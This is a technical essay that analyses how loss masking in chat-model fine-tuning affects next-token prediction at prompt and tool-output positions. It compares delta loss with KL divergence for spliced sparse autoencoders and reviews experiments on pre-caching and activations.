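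KL divergence is never negative, so the expected loss can't fall by more than $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The size of a drop is therefore a lower bound on this divergence, which measures how far the clean model's predictions were from the distribution of the text. Ignoring sampling error, Qwen's drop of 0.51 nats means that the divergence was at least 0.51 nats on the Alpaca instructions.

Suppose the clean model generated the text itself at temperature 1.0. Then $q = p$, the second term vanishes, and the expected delta loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$, which can't be negative. Lieberum and colleagues sampled their rollouts this way, so their delta loss on those rollouts estimates the KL divergence, provided they didn't also cut off unlikely tokens. A base model nearly meets this condition on ordinary text, which is why delta loss was a good measure of fidelity before researchers applied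 it to chat models.

Delta loss and KL divergence can differ. KL divergence weights every token by the clean model's probability for it, while delta loss uses only the token the writer chose. Cross-entropy treats that token as having probability 1, but this does not make the weighting factor in the KL formula 1. The two measures agree on average only if the writer chooses tokens with the probabilities the clean model assigns them.

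A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the difference. Let the clean model's probabilities be $p = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05)$ and the spliced model's $p' = (0.70, 0.15, 0.15)$. The distance between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = 0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.70} + 2 \times 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.15} = 0.226 - 0.110 = 0.116$$

If the user writes the second token, the loss falls from 3.00 to 1.90, a delta loss of −1.10. The splice has made the model less sure of its favourite token, and the user happened to write something else. With other writers the same splice gives quite different results:

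| Who writes the next token | Chance of each token | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 0.105 | 0.357 | +0.251 |
| Clean model, temperature 1.0 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.394 | 0.511 | +0.116 |
| A slightly less predictable user | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.683 | 0.665 | −0.019 |
| A user who writes the second token | 0, 1, 0 | 2.996 | 1.897 | −1.099 |

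The clean and spliced models are the same in all four rows. The expected delta loss crosses zero when the user departs from the model's favourite token about 19% of the time, compared with the 10% predicted by the clean model. At that point, loss recovered would be 100% even though the spliced model would differ from the clean one by 0.116 nats. A delta loss near zero on user text therefore doesn't prove that the spliced model is a good copy. Mistral's base-model SAE left the prompt loss unchanged at 3.25, with a loss recovered of 99.95%, but nearly half of the variance in the activations was unexplained.

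In the first row, the writer samples greedily, always picking the clean model's most probable token, so the clean loss is only 0.105 in the example, compared with 0.394 when the same model samples at temperature 1.0. Kissane and colleagues' rollouts were also sampled greedily. Mistral's clean loss of 0.16 on them means that it typically gave the chosen token a probability of about 0.85, which is unsurprising because each token was its own most probable choice. The contrast between 0.16 on rollouts and 3.25 on prompts therefore exaggerates how much better the model predicts assistant text than user text.

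Delta loss also stops matching KL divergence on greedy text. In the example, delta loss is 0.251 and the KL divergence is 0.116, so the splice looks about twice as harmful as it is on text that the model would normally write. Delta loss can also understate the harm, because a splice that made the model more confident in its most likely token would lower the loss on greedy text even though it had changed the predictions. So the increases in the rollout column show that splicing disturbed the models, but their exact sizes don't measure how much.

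In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, training a spliced model to match the clean one more closely also raised its cross-entropy loss. Splicing their SAE into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, but the KL divergence from the clean model was 495, compared with 109 for a standard SAE. (The 495 appears to be a sum over passages of up to 512 tokens, which would make it about 1 nat per token.) Zeng and colleagues then kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder a little further, with an added penalty on the KL divergence. The KL divergence fell to 98, and the loss rose from 0.20 nats below the clean model's to 0.07 nats above it.

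Zeng and colleagues see the high KL divergence as a sign that the reconstruction sharpens the model's predictions, not as damage. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict web text better, but not if the aim is a faithful copy.

### Mismatch or flattening

The derivation confirms part of Lieberum and colleagues' explanation. If the expected loss on user prompts falls, the clean model's predictions must differ from what users write. That mismatch makes a drop possible, but it doesn't explain why a lossy copy of an activation should move the predictions towards what users write rather than in some other direction. Mistral's chat version has a higher loss on the Pile than its base version (1.70 against 1.51), so it had room to improve there too, yet splicing in the chat-model SAE raised that loss. Zeng and colleagues found much the same when they trained ordinary one-layer SAEs at all 16 layers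 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each SAE raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.39 nats on the web text where their own method lowered it.

An SAE may lower the loss on user prompts by undoing some of the fine-tuning. An SAE from the base model has learned only the features that the base model uses, so it may drop whatever chat tuning added and leave the network predicting user text more as it did after pretraining. This explanation fits Gemma 2 9B IT and Qwen, where the base-model SAE lowered the loss and the chat-model SAE raised it. It doesn't fit Mistral or the first Gemma, where the only SAE that lowered the loss came from the chat model, though those two drops are small enough to be noise.

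The rival explanation is that the chat model is overconfident about what users will write, and reconstruction error blurs its predictions by moving probability from the top token to the rest. This doesn't involve the base model. Users often write something other than the top token, so the average loss falls. This happens in the three-token example, where the spliced model has no more information about users than the clean one and ranks the tokens in the same order. Blurring would also explain why every SAE raised the loss on greedy rollouts, where the top token is always correct.

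A test with temperature can separate the two. Dividing a model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by a temperature $T$ gives

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

which flattens the distribution when $T$ is above 1 and never changes the ranking of the tokens. In the example, a temperature of about 1.88 turns $(0.90, 0.05, 0.05)$ into $(0.70, 0.15, 0.15)$ without any SAE.

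For real prompts, the researcher would use some of the user text to find the temperature that minimises each model's loss, then compare the clean and spliced models on the remaining text at those temperatures. If the spliced model's advantage disappears, the clean model was too confident, and flattening accounts for the drop in loss. If the spliced model still has the lower loss, the splice has moved probability towards the words users write in a way that a change of temperature can't. This would support the idea that the SAE restores something from pretraining, which the researcher could check by measuring whether the spliced predictions had moved closer to the base model's. Neither of the 2024 teams reports such a test.

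An easier check is to split the tokens by whether the clean model's top guess was right. Flattening should raise the loss where the guess was right and lower it where it was wrong, as in the example (+0.25 and −1.10). Zeng and colleagues made this split on web text and found the opposite: the loss fell by 0.44 nats where the top guess was right and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. Their SAE made the model more confident, and the overall loss fell because the decrease on correct guesses outweighed the increase on the others.

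Their method uses the actual next token to choose the layer, but this does not explain the negative delta loss. When they chose the layer with the model's own top guess instead, the result was almost the same (−0.206 against −0.197). So flattening is not the only way to get a negative delta loss. Their SAE is unusual, though, and ordinary SAEs may well behave differently on user prompts.

Even a clear result from the temperature test would not settle what role the loss mask plays. Fine-tuning could make a model overconfident on all text, and the mask could prevent training from correcting this on user text. The mask would then explain why the overconfidence persisted, even if splicing reduced the loss by flattening the model's predictions. To isolate the mask's effect, a researcher would need two chat models tuned from the same base on the same conversations, one with prompt loss and one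 without, like the pairs that Shi and colleagues trained. Running the splicing test on both would show whether the loss drops less when the model has learned to predict prompts. The loss mask is a plausible cause of the mismatch, but nobody has shown that it is the main one.

### When cross-entropy is still the right score

Cross-entropy is still the right score if the goal is to predict users, and by that score Qwen's chat model does better with the base-model SAE spliced in. However, a differently tuned model or simply a different temperature might predict users better than splicing in the SAE does.

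Delta loss also measures fidelity on text that the clean model sampled at temperature 1.0, but noisily. In the three-token example, each sampled token changes the loss by either +0.25 or −1.10, and the average approaches 0.116 only over many tokens. Computing the KL divergence from the full distributions avoids this noise.

On user prompts, a large delta loss in either direction is still informative, because the loss can't move far unless the probabilities of the actual tokens have changed a lot. Gemma's rise from 6.43 to 46.40 shows that its base-model SAE broke the network, regardless of the users' habits. Qwen's drop of 0.51 means the probability of the user's actual next token rose by a factor of about 1.7 on geometric average, which is a substantial change for a reconstruction meant to be a copy.

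## Whether fine-tuning makes models worse at predicting prompt tokens

Fine-tuning may cause the mismatch between a chat model's predictions and what users write, or the base model may already have had it. Finding out requires scoring the same text before and after fine-tuning, without an autoencoder. The best experiments of this kind are on agents, where the masked text is tool output. There is less evidence on user messages, and the chat template makes it harder to interpret.

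### The same trajectories under two loss masks

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 recordings of a larger model working at a computer terminal. In each recording, or trajectory, the larger model reads a task, types commands and reads what the terminal prints, over several turns. Observation tokens, here the terminal's output, make up about 45% of the 0.71 billion tokens. The training loss was

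$$L_\lambda = -\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,A} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t\,\in\,O} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{|A| + \lambda\,|O|}$$

where $A$ is the set of tokens that the agent wrote and $O$ is the set of observation tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the usual mask for agents, and the team calls the result ActionSFT. Setting it to 1 makes every observation token count as much as every token of the agent's, and the team calls that result ActObs. The data, the 781 training steps and the learning rate schedule stayed the same. Both versions mask the task prompt, so the comparison covers tool output but not user text.

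The team then scored the models on 300 held-out trajectories. Each model processed the recorded text and assigned a probability to every observation token, given everything before it. The models generated no text during this test, so they were all scored on the same tokens in the same contexts.

ActionSFT predicted terminal output worse than the model it started from across most of the length of an observation, while ActObs predicted it better. Every observation in this dataset opens with the same short label marking new terminal output, and ActObs improved most there, as expected for text that never varies. But it also improved at later positions, and on shell prompts, error lines and the rest of the output, so memorising the label doesn't explain the whole improvement.

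This is strong evidence that the mask matters, because the training recipe was otherwise the same. ActionSFT became worse at predicting observation tokens even though its training context included hundreds of millions of them.

The paper calls its starting models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, "base models", but Qwen uses those names for its chat models and adds "-Base" to the names of the pretrained ones. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more round of masked fine-tuning on a model that has already been through several, not how much worse a model gets at prediction between pretraining and chat.

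### What the gradients explain

A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues saved copies of the models during training. For each copy, they used the same 256 held-out trajectories to compute the gradient of the loss on the agent's tokens and the gradient of the loss on observations. They compared the two gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

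At the start the similarity was 0.83, so a step that improved the prediction of commands would also have improved the prediction of the terminal's replies. Within 10 to 20 steps it had dropped until it was indistinguishable from zero, and it stayed there. The effect on the observation loss of a small step of size $\eta$ against the action gradient is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{obs}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{obs}} \cdot g_{\text{act}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\; g_{\text{act}}^{\top} H_{\text{obs}}\; g_{\text{act}}$$

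where $g_{\text{act}}$ and $g_{\text{obs}}$ are the two gradients and $H_{\text{obs}}$ describes how the observation loss curves. When the gradients are perpendicular, the first term vanishes. That explains why training on actions soon stops helping with observations, but not why observation prediction gets worse.

The increase in observation loss must have another cause. One possible cause is the second term, which is positive wherever the observation loss curves upward along the step. Slight conflicts between the gradients, too small to distinguish from noise, could also add up over hundreds of steps. The optimiser also rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the real steps don't follow $g_{\text{act}}$ exactly. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

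Late in ActionSFT's training, the observation gradient was about 41 times as long as the action gradient, while under ActObs it stayed about half as long. Much of the 41-fold ratio arises because the action gradient shrinks as the model learns to imitate the recorded commands, so the ratio is not a measure of damage to observation prediction. It does mean that ActionSFT had nearly finished learning to predict actions while its loss on observations still had a steep slope, so a little training on observations would probably have improved their prediction quickly.

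### Whether better prediction makes a better agent

After fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues trained all the models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several rollouts for each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They used no observation loss at this stage. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, the 4B model that started from ActObs solved 7.2% of tasks in a single attempt, against 5.6% for the one that started from ActionSFT. At 8B, the ActionSFT model did better on single attempts (12.3% against 11.0%), as it had before reinforcement learning (9.2% against 7.9%). The 8B ActObs model did better when the models had 16 attempts at each task (27.0% against 23.6%).

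The standard errors are about half a point for single attempts and a little over one point for 16 attempts. They reflect only random variation between individual attempts, not differences between training runs.

One control makes it harder to attribute the agent's later success to its knowledge of terminals. When the team replaced the observations with production logs unrelated to the commands, the fine-tuned 8B model still solved 7.9% of tasks in one attempt, the same as with real observations. Observations from the wrong trajectory cut the figure to 3.7%. The team reports no reinforcement learning run from the model trained on unrelated logs, so it is unclear whether the later advantage of ActObs depends on predicting the right output.

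Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested that dependence in a different setting. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write out the next observation, and rewarded it for resembling the true one, for resembling an observation from some other point in the data, or at random. A second model then judged whether the predictions were right. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the results were:

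| Reward | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.75% | 11.48% |
| Resembling the true observation | 57.00% | 37.30% |
| Resembling a mismatched observation | 27.25% | 34.55% |
| Random | 52.75% | 30.41% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at prediction but tripled its success at the tasks. An evaluator therefore can't infer either task success or prediction quality at masked positions from the other.

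### Reinforcement learning with and without observation targets

Because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own rollouts and not on someone else's text, it may disturb the model's other predictions less. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO* (a different system from the ECHO-2 framework), compared ordinary GRPO with a version that adds the cross-entropy on terminal output, multiplied by 0.05. They scored the models on 2,168 trajectories generated by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. GRPO alone raised the models' success at tasks but barely changed their cross-entropy on terminal output. With the added loss, cross-entropy fell sharply:

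| Tasks in the test | Qwen3-8B (nats) | Qwen3-14B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 held out from the training collection | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| 71 from other sources | 0.46 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.31 |
| 100 from a benchmark for small models | 0.35 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.23 |

Testing on another model's trajectories is an important part of the design. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the weight on the observation loss to 0.2, some runs collapsed into useless commands whose output was easy to predict. Tested on its own rollouts, such a model would have had a very low cross-entropy, although it had learned only to issue commands with predictable output.

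Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, found that training with GRPO alone made a model worse at predicting observations. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld and tested it on 256 unseen cases, using perplexity on the next observation and an eight-option quiz. The wrong options were real outcomes of other actions in the same situation.

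| Model | Perplexity | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.81 | 0.28 |
| GRPO | 1.98 | 0.22 |
| GRPO with observation targets | 1.38 | 0.42 |

The rise in perplexity from 1.81 to 1.98 is 0.09 nats per token. The quiz is a useful second measure because overconfidence alone can worsen a model's perplexity, while the quiz tests whether the model can still tell the outcomes apart. But the drop in quiz score from 0.28 to 0.22 is about 15 questions out of 256, which could be chance. The gain from observation targets is too large to be chance.

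The two teams may disagree about plain GRPO because they used different models and environments. Neither found a clear loss of ability, but their results don't contradict the drop that Zhang and colleagues found under supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitated another model's text at ten times the learning rate.

Lu and colleagues also show how a few tokens can distort an average over observations. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, search results contain random product codes, and the model gave one fragment of a code a probability of $9.4 \times 10^{-13}$, a loss of 27.7 nats. In an observation of about 370 tokens, the average length in their sample, that token alone raises the mean loss by 0.075 nats per token, nearly as much as the whole effect of GRPO in ALFWorld. Of the 1,000 least probable tokens they sampled, 81% were noise of this kind and 0.2% carried information that mattered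 for the task.

For this reason Lu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in training with a loss of $1 - p$ on tokens whose probability $p$ was at most 0.2, and no loss on the others. Their agent solved 77.9% of ALFWorld tasks with their method, 70.0% with plain GRPO, and 68.5% with ordinary cross-entropy. Shrivastava and colleagues had good results with cross-entropy at a weight of 0.05, but their agents got worse at 0.1. Lu and colleagues let the weight rise to 1 when rollouts failed, which may be why cross-entropy did badly for them. *Antares* (2026), a family of models that look for security flaws in code, also moves away from exact tokens, using a representation of the observation as the training target. This gave its agents a better starting point than either the usual mask or token prediction.

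### User messages

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), a paper on building simulators of human users, measured perplexity on user messages in two collections of real conversations, WildChat and PRISM. It compared base and instruct versions of two Llama models (instruct is Meta's name for its chat models). It repeated each measurement with an added "intent", a sentence summarising what the user wanted.

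| User messages from | Llama3.2-1b: base → instruct | Fall (nats) | Llama3-8b: base → instruct | Fall (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 37.68 → 26.08 | 0.37 | 98.29 → 26.19 | 1.32 |
| WildChat, with intent | 29.09 → 16.08 | 0.59 | 48.13 → 21.40 | 0.81 |
| PRISM | 84.00 → 35.02 | 0.87 | 89.98 → 40.25 | 0.80 |
| PRISM, with intent | 53.54 → 20.80 | 0.95 | 40.86 → 36.29 | 0.12 |

The instruct model has the lower perplexity in all eight comparisons. Taken at face value, these results suggest that fine-tuning made the models much better at predicting users' words, even if the loss mask excluded those words.

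The same paper also reports a result that suggests the opposite. Naous and colleagues fine-tuned both the base and instruct versions of the models to write the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. On PRISM, the 8B simulator trained from the instruct model reached a perplexity of 27.25. The one trained from the base model reached 14.92 without the intent and 7.42 with it. An automatic detector of AI-written text also rated the base-derived simulator's messages as more human, with an average score of 80 against 57 (real users scored 90). If the base model contained so much less information about users, it should have been the worse starting point.

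### Markers the base model doesn't know

The conflict mostly disappears if the base model's high perplexity reflects the way the researchers presented the text. A base model that never saw a chat template during pretraining can't make use of the template's markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The study had to use plain prompts for the base model and chat-formatted ones for the instruct model. The paper warns that its comparison therefore mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the template.

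Several details in the Llama figures suggest a similar problem. On WildChat without the intent, the 8B base model does far worse than the 1B base model, at 98.29 against 37.68. Larger base models normally predict ordinary text better, so something about the input probably hurt the larger model's predictions. The intent also helped the 8B base model far more than the 8B instruct model, lowering loss on PRISM by 0.79 nats per token compared with 0.10. Each intent begins by stating in plain English that the model is a user chatting with an assistant. The instruct model could infer this from the template, but the base model may have needed the explicit statement. The 1B models don't fit this explanation, because the intent helped the instruct version slightly more.

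The comparison also favoured the instruct models because Naous and colleagues tried several prompts for them, including instructions to make occasional typos and to be lazy about typing, and kept the one with the lowest perplexity on WildChat validation data.

Simply not knowing who is speaking can't account for a gap of 1.32 nats per token, however. Suppose that the base model could predict a user's message $x$ with probability $p_{\text{user}}(x)$ if it knew that a user was about to write, and that the context leads it to give this possibility a probability of $w$. Its overall probability for the message is then at least $w\,p_{\text{user}}(x)$, so

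$$-\log p(x) \le -\log p_{\text{user}}(x) + \log\frac{1}{w}$$

The extra $\log(1/w)$ is added to the loss at most once per message. If $w$ is 1/1000, that is 6.9 nats, or 0.69 nats per token for a ten-token message and 0.07 for a hundred-token message. To produce a gap of 1.32 nats per token over a hundred tokens, $w$ would have to be about $e^{-132}$. Long messages also dominate an average over tokens. So either the unfamiliar markers do more than fail to inform the model, perhaps by feeding meaningless vectors into every later layer, or the instruct model is better at predicting users. The figures don't show how much each contributes.

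Fine-tuning on user messages removes most of the problem with the markers, because a model learns fixed text quickly. In the ECHO experiments, the loss on standard warning messages fell from about 5.6 nats to less than 0.05 within 60 training steps. After a million training examples, both Llama simulators had learned the format, so the comparison between them depends on what else was in their starting weights.

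That comparison is also limited, because it measures how well a model learns to predict users, not how well it predicted them beforehand. Naous and colleagues suggest that instruct models do worse because their training data, much of it synthetic, is far from the way people write. Another possibility is that heavily tuned weights are harder to retrain. The model that started from the 8B instruct weights ended up worse than the one that started from the 1B instruct weights (27.25 against 18.45), an odd result that suggests the training settings didn't suit the 8B model. The paper gives one learning rate and doesn't mention a separate search for the instruct models.

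Smaller studies don't settle whether a user simulator should start from a base model or a chat model. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B-Base imitated users' behaviour on a writing task slightly better than the chat version did, without further training. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which builds a simulator for each user, compared both starting points on two users and chose an instruct model with a small add-on for each person, partly because of cost.

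Base models do better on plain text, which avoids the problem of the template. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports a perplexity on Wikipedia articles of 12.66 for Llama-2-7b and 17.04 for its chat version, a difference of 0.30 nats per token. Further fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose lowered the chat model's perplexity to between 15 and 16, which suggests that chat tuning had shifted the model's predictions without erasing all of the knowledge behind them.

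Wikipedia articles differ from user messages, though, and an average can hide differences between kinds of text. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another, also found that the chat versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, another open model, had higher perplexity overall. But the chat versions predicted conversational phrases better. It found 26 kinds of text on which Llama-2-7B and its chat version differed, and the chat version did better on 17 of them.

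*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* provides the most direct evidence on prompts. It reports that ordinary masked tuning lowered the probability of the Tülu 2 training prompts, which points in the opposite direction from the Llama table. The experiment started from pretrained models, and the team knew exactly which tokens carried loss. However, the tuned models had already read these prompts during training, so the result doesn't show what happens on new messages from real users.

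### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The experiments on tool output show that supervised fine-tuning on an agent's actions alone can make a chat model worse at predicting what the terminal prints, and that including the output in the loss prevents this. Reinforcement learning alone has little or no effect. The evidence on user messages is less clear. We can't conclude from the low perplexity of the Llama instruct models that fine-tuning improved their knowledge of users, or from the poor performance of simulators trained from them that it destroyed that knowledge.

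A cleaner test would use two chat models tuned from the same base model, one with prompt loss and one without. This is the same pair that would isolate the mask's effect on splicing. The researcher would score both models and the base model on new messages written by people, using the same tokens and conversation history for all three. Training on the template would give neither tuned model an advantage over the other.

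The chat template puts the base model at a disadvantage. One solution is to score every model twice, once in the template and once as a plain transcript that marks turns with ordinary words such as "User" and "Assistant", though the plain version may put the tuned models at a disadvantage. Another is to train only the base model's vectors for the template's markers and freeze everything else, which teaches it the format while changing little of what it has learned about users. Any search for a good prompt should test the same number of prompts on each model, using text outside the test set.

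The scores should cover only the words that users typed, and first messages should be scored separately from later ones because they have no earlier conversation to show who is speaking. Refitting each model's temperature on separate text, as in the test for flattened predictions, would show how much of any difference between the models comes from overconfidence. If a tuned model then does worse than the base model in both formats, it has become worse at predicting users. If it does better in the template but worse in the plain transcript, fine-tuning has made its predictions depend on the format, and a single before-and-after number would depend on which format the researcher chose.

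## What fine-tuning does to activations at prompt positions

A chat model can become worse at predicting its prompt in two ways. It may stop computing something the prediction needs, or it may still compute it but no longer turn it into the right next token in its last layers. Cross-entropy doesn't distinguish between these cases. The difference matters for the model's answer, because the answer depends on what later positions take from the prompt's activations, not on the model's predictions of the user's next word.

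### How the response loss reaches the prompt

Each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. For attention, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its residual stream. A later position compares its query with the earlier keys, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the earlier values.

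Take a network with only two layers, and let $r_i^{(1)}$ be the state that leaves layer 1 at position $i$ and enters layer 2. One attention head (a layer has several, working side by side) then computes

$$k_i = W_K\, r_i^{(1)}, \qquad v_i = W_V\, r_i^{(1)}, \qquad a_j = \sum_{i \le j} \alpha_{ji}\, v_i$$

where $a_j$ is what position $j$ receives and $\alpha_{ji}$ is the weight it gives to position $i$.

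In the conversation about capitals, the user's word "Chile" is at position 11. Its state after layer 1 supplies a key and a value to layer 2. Position 13, where the assistant's turn opens, needs them to produce "Santiago", and that prediction carries loss. So does the prediction at position 14, that the answer ends there. If the model gives "Santiago" too low a probability, the gradient runs back from position 13 through the key and value into the state at position 11, and from there into the layer 1 weights that produced it. With $\ell_j$ for the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and leaving out the constant that averages the loss, the gradients at a masked position such as 11 are

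$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i^{(1)}} = \sum_{j>i} m_{j+1}\left(W_K^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial k_i} + W_V^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial v_i}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i^{(2)}} = m_{i+1}\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial r_i^{(2)}} = 0$$

The second equation is about the state that leaves layer 2, the last layer. No later position can read this state because there are no further layers, so at position 11 the network uses it only to predict the next token, a question mark. The mask removes that prediction from the loss, so the response loss gives the state no gradient.

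The same holds for the last layer of a network with dozens of layers. A state low in the network can influence the answer through many later layers, a state entering the last layer can influence it only through that layer, and a state leaving the last layer can't influence it at all. The exception is the last token before the assistant's text, such as position 13, because its final output predicts the first word of the answer.

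Generation doesn't use these outputs either. The software runs the prompt through the network and stores the keys and values of every layer, but it needs a next-token distribution only at the last prompt position, to choose the first token of the answer. It discards the distributions at earlier positions or never computes them. An evaluator who scores a user's message is therefore measuring outputs that aren't used in normal generation, and a change confined to those outputs can't alter the response.

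The final output at position 11 changes even though its gradient is zero. The network applies the same layer 2 weights at every position, so training them to produce "Santiago" at position 13 also changes what they produce at position 11. The state coming in from layer 1 has changed too.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the training signal behind any state into three parts. The direct part comes from the prediction made at the same position. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the state through attention. The shared part comes from every path that bypasses the state but trains the same weights. They worked with ordinary training, in which every prediction counts. Setting the masked losses to zero in their formulas gives the following for an ordinary prompt position:

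| State at the prompt position | Direct | Pre-cached | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the last layer | zero | present | present |
| Leaving the last layer | zero | zero | present |

During pretraining, the state at "Chile" had to help predict both the next word and later words. Masked fine-tuning keeps only the second requirement. How much this changes the state depends on how much the two requirements conflict.

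### Features for the next token and features for later

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, studied that conflict in pretraining. Earlier work had shown that a model's activations at one position help predict tokens further ahead. Wu et al. considered two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. Under pre-caching, the model computes features to help with later tokens even though they are useless for predicting the next one. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be the ones that later positions need.

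Their starting point is a way of sorting the gradient. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $i=j$ train each position for its own prediction, and the terms with $j>i$ train it to improve later predictions. Only the $j>i$ terms can produce pre-caching. Wu and colleagues removed them by blocking the gradient from each prediction to the states at earlier positions. The resulting model, which they call myopic, can still read earlier states, but training never adjusts those states to improve later predictions.

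At a prompt position, masked fine-tuning does nearly the opposite of myopic training, since it deletes the term with $i=j$ and keeps the terms for which $j$ predicts a response token. The myopic experiments therefore measure how much of what later positions need would be present even without gradient from those positions' losses, but they don't show what a loss mask does.

In a task built to require pre-caching, the answer is almost nothing. At each step the network received a random number $x_n$. It usually had to return $x_n$, but with probability $p$ it had to return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this easily if each position computes $\sin(10x_n)$ in advance, even though its own output doesn't depend on it.

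With $p = 0.01$, no later position needs a given sine about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). The normally trained network computed the sines anyway. Its loss, divided by $p$, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. Wu and colleagues also fitted linear probes, simple models that predict a quantity from the activations. After the first layer of the normal network, the probes found the sine of the current number but not those of earlier numbers, which appeared only after the second layer had collected them.

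On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. The team trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Training | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading earlier states from the frozen normal model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

Access to earlier states lowers the normal model's loss by 2.05 nats and the myopic model's by 1.93 nats, or 94% as much. So in a small model, most of what later positions use from earlier states is already there because it helps predict the next token.

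The third row shows how much worse each position predicts the next token because it also computes information for later positions. When another model supplied the earlier states, so that each position only had to make its own prediction, the loss fell by just 0.02 nats. The experiment doesn't measure how much an answer would improve if the prompt positions no longer had to predict the user's next word, which matters more for masked fine-tuning.

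If the features that help the model produce its response also predict the user's next word, the response loss will tend to preserve them, even though the model isn't being trained on that prediction. This effect may be weaker in large models. When Wu and colleagues continued training the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the disadvantage of myopic training grew with size. The true disadvantage could be larger, because the models started from normally trained checkpoints and some of their pre-cached features may have survived the myopic training.

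The size of the gap also depends heavily on the data and the model. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny networks on simple children's stories and got a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without, a gap of 0.76 nats, which is six times the one for GPT-2. Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of network. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that recorded how far into the story a token was than to these grammatical features. So a model's representation of the grammar of a user's message probably doesn't depend much on training from later tokens, while its representation of broader properties of the message may.

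One of their toy tasks resembles a prompt followed by an answer. The first half of each sequence is random tokens. The second half repeats whichever tokens most often came right after the token "A" in the first half. To succeed, the network must record which tokens in the first half follow an "A", even though this information doesn't help it predict the random tokens. Myopic networks couldn't learn the task at all.

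Rofin and colleagues' experiment with the board game Othello gives some indication of how well a network represents a feature without direct training. A network trained to predict legal moves from a list of past moves also learns to represent the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, they couldn't distinguish the direct contribution from zero, but the pre-cached and shared contributions were positive. The total was smaller than for squares that do affect the next legal moves (a 95% interval of 4.4 to 10.1, against 12.1 to 19.1). Probes also recovered the irrelevant squares less accurately, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

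A masked prompt position is similar in that it receives no direct training but still receives the other two kinds. But the Othello network learned from scratch, while fine-tuning starts from a base model that already has its features. The lack of direct training may matter less for keeping a feature than for learning it.

### Degraded, changed or repurposed

Three outcomes are possible for a state at a prompt position, and each needs its own test.

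The state is *degraded* if it has lost information that the base model's state contained. A researcher could test this by training a fresh readout on each model's activations to predict the user's next token, then comparing the two readouts on new text. The model's own output layers are a fixed readout, and they may fail to predict the token even if the state still contains the information.

The state has merely *changed* if its values differ but a newly trained readout performs as well as before. Suppose the base model's state at "Chile" indicates, along one direction, that the question is about to end, and fine-tuning moves this signal to another direction. The loss on the question mark could rise sharply even though the network still encodes as much information about the sentence.

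An activation at a prompt position has been *repurposed* if it contributes more to the response than it did in the base model. Showing this requires intervening on the activation, because it can contain information that no later position uses. Repurposing can also come with degradation, if features for the answer displace features for predicting the next word.

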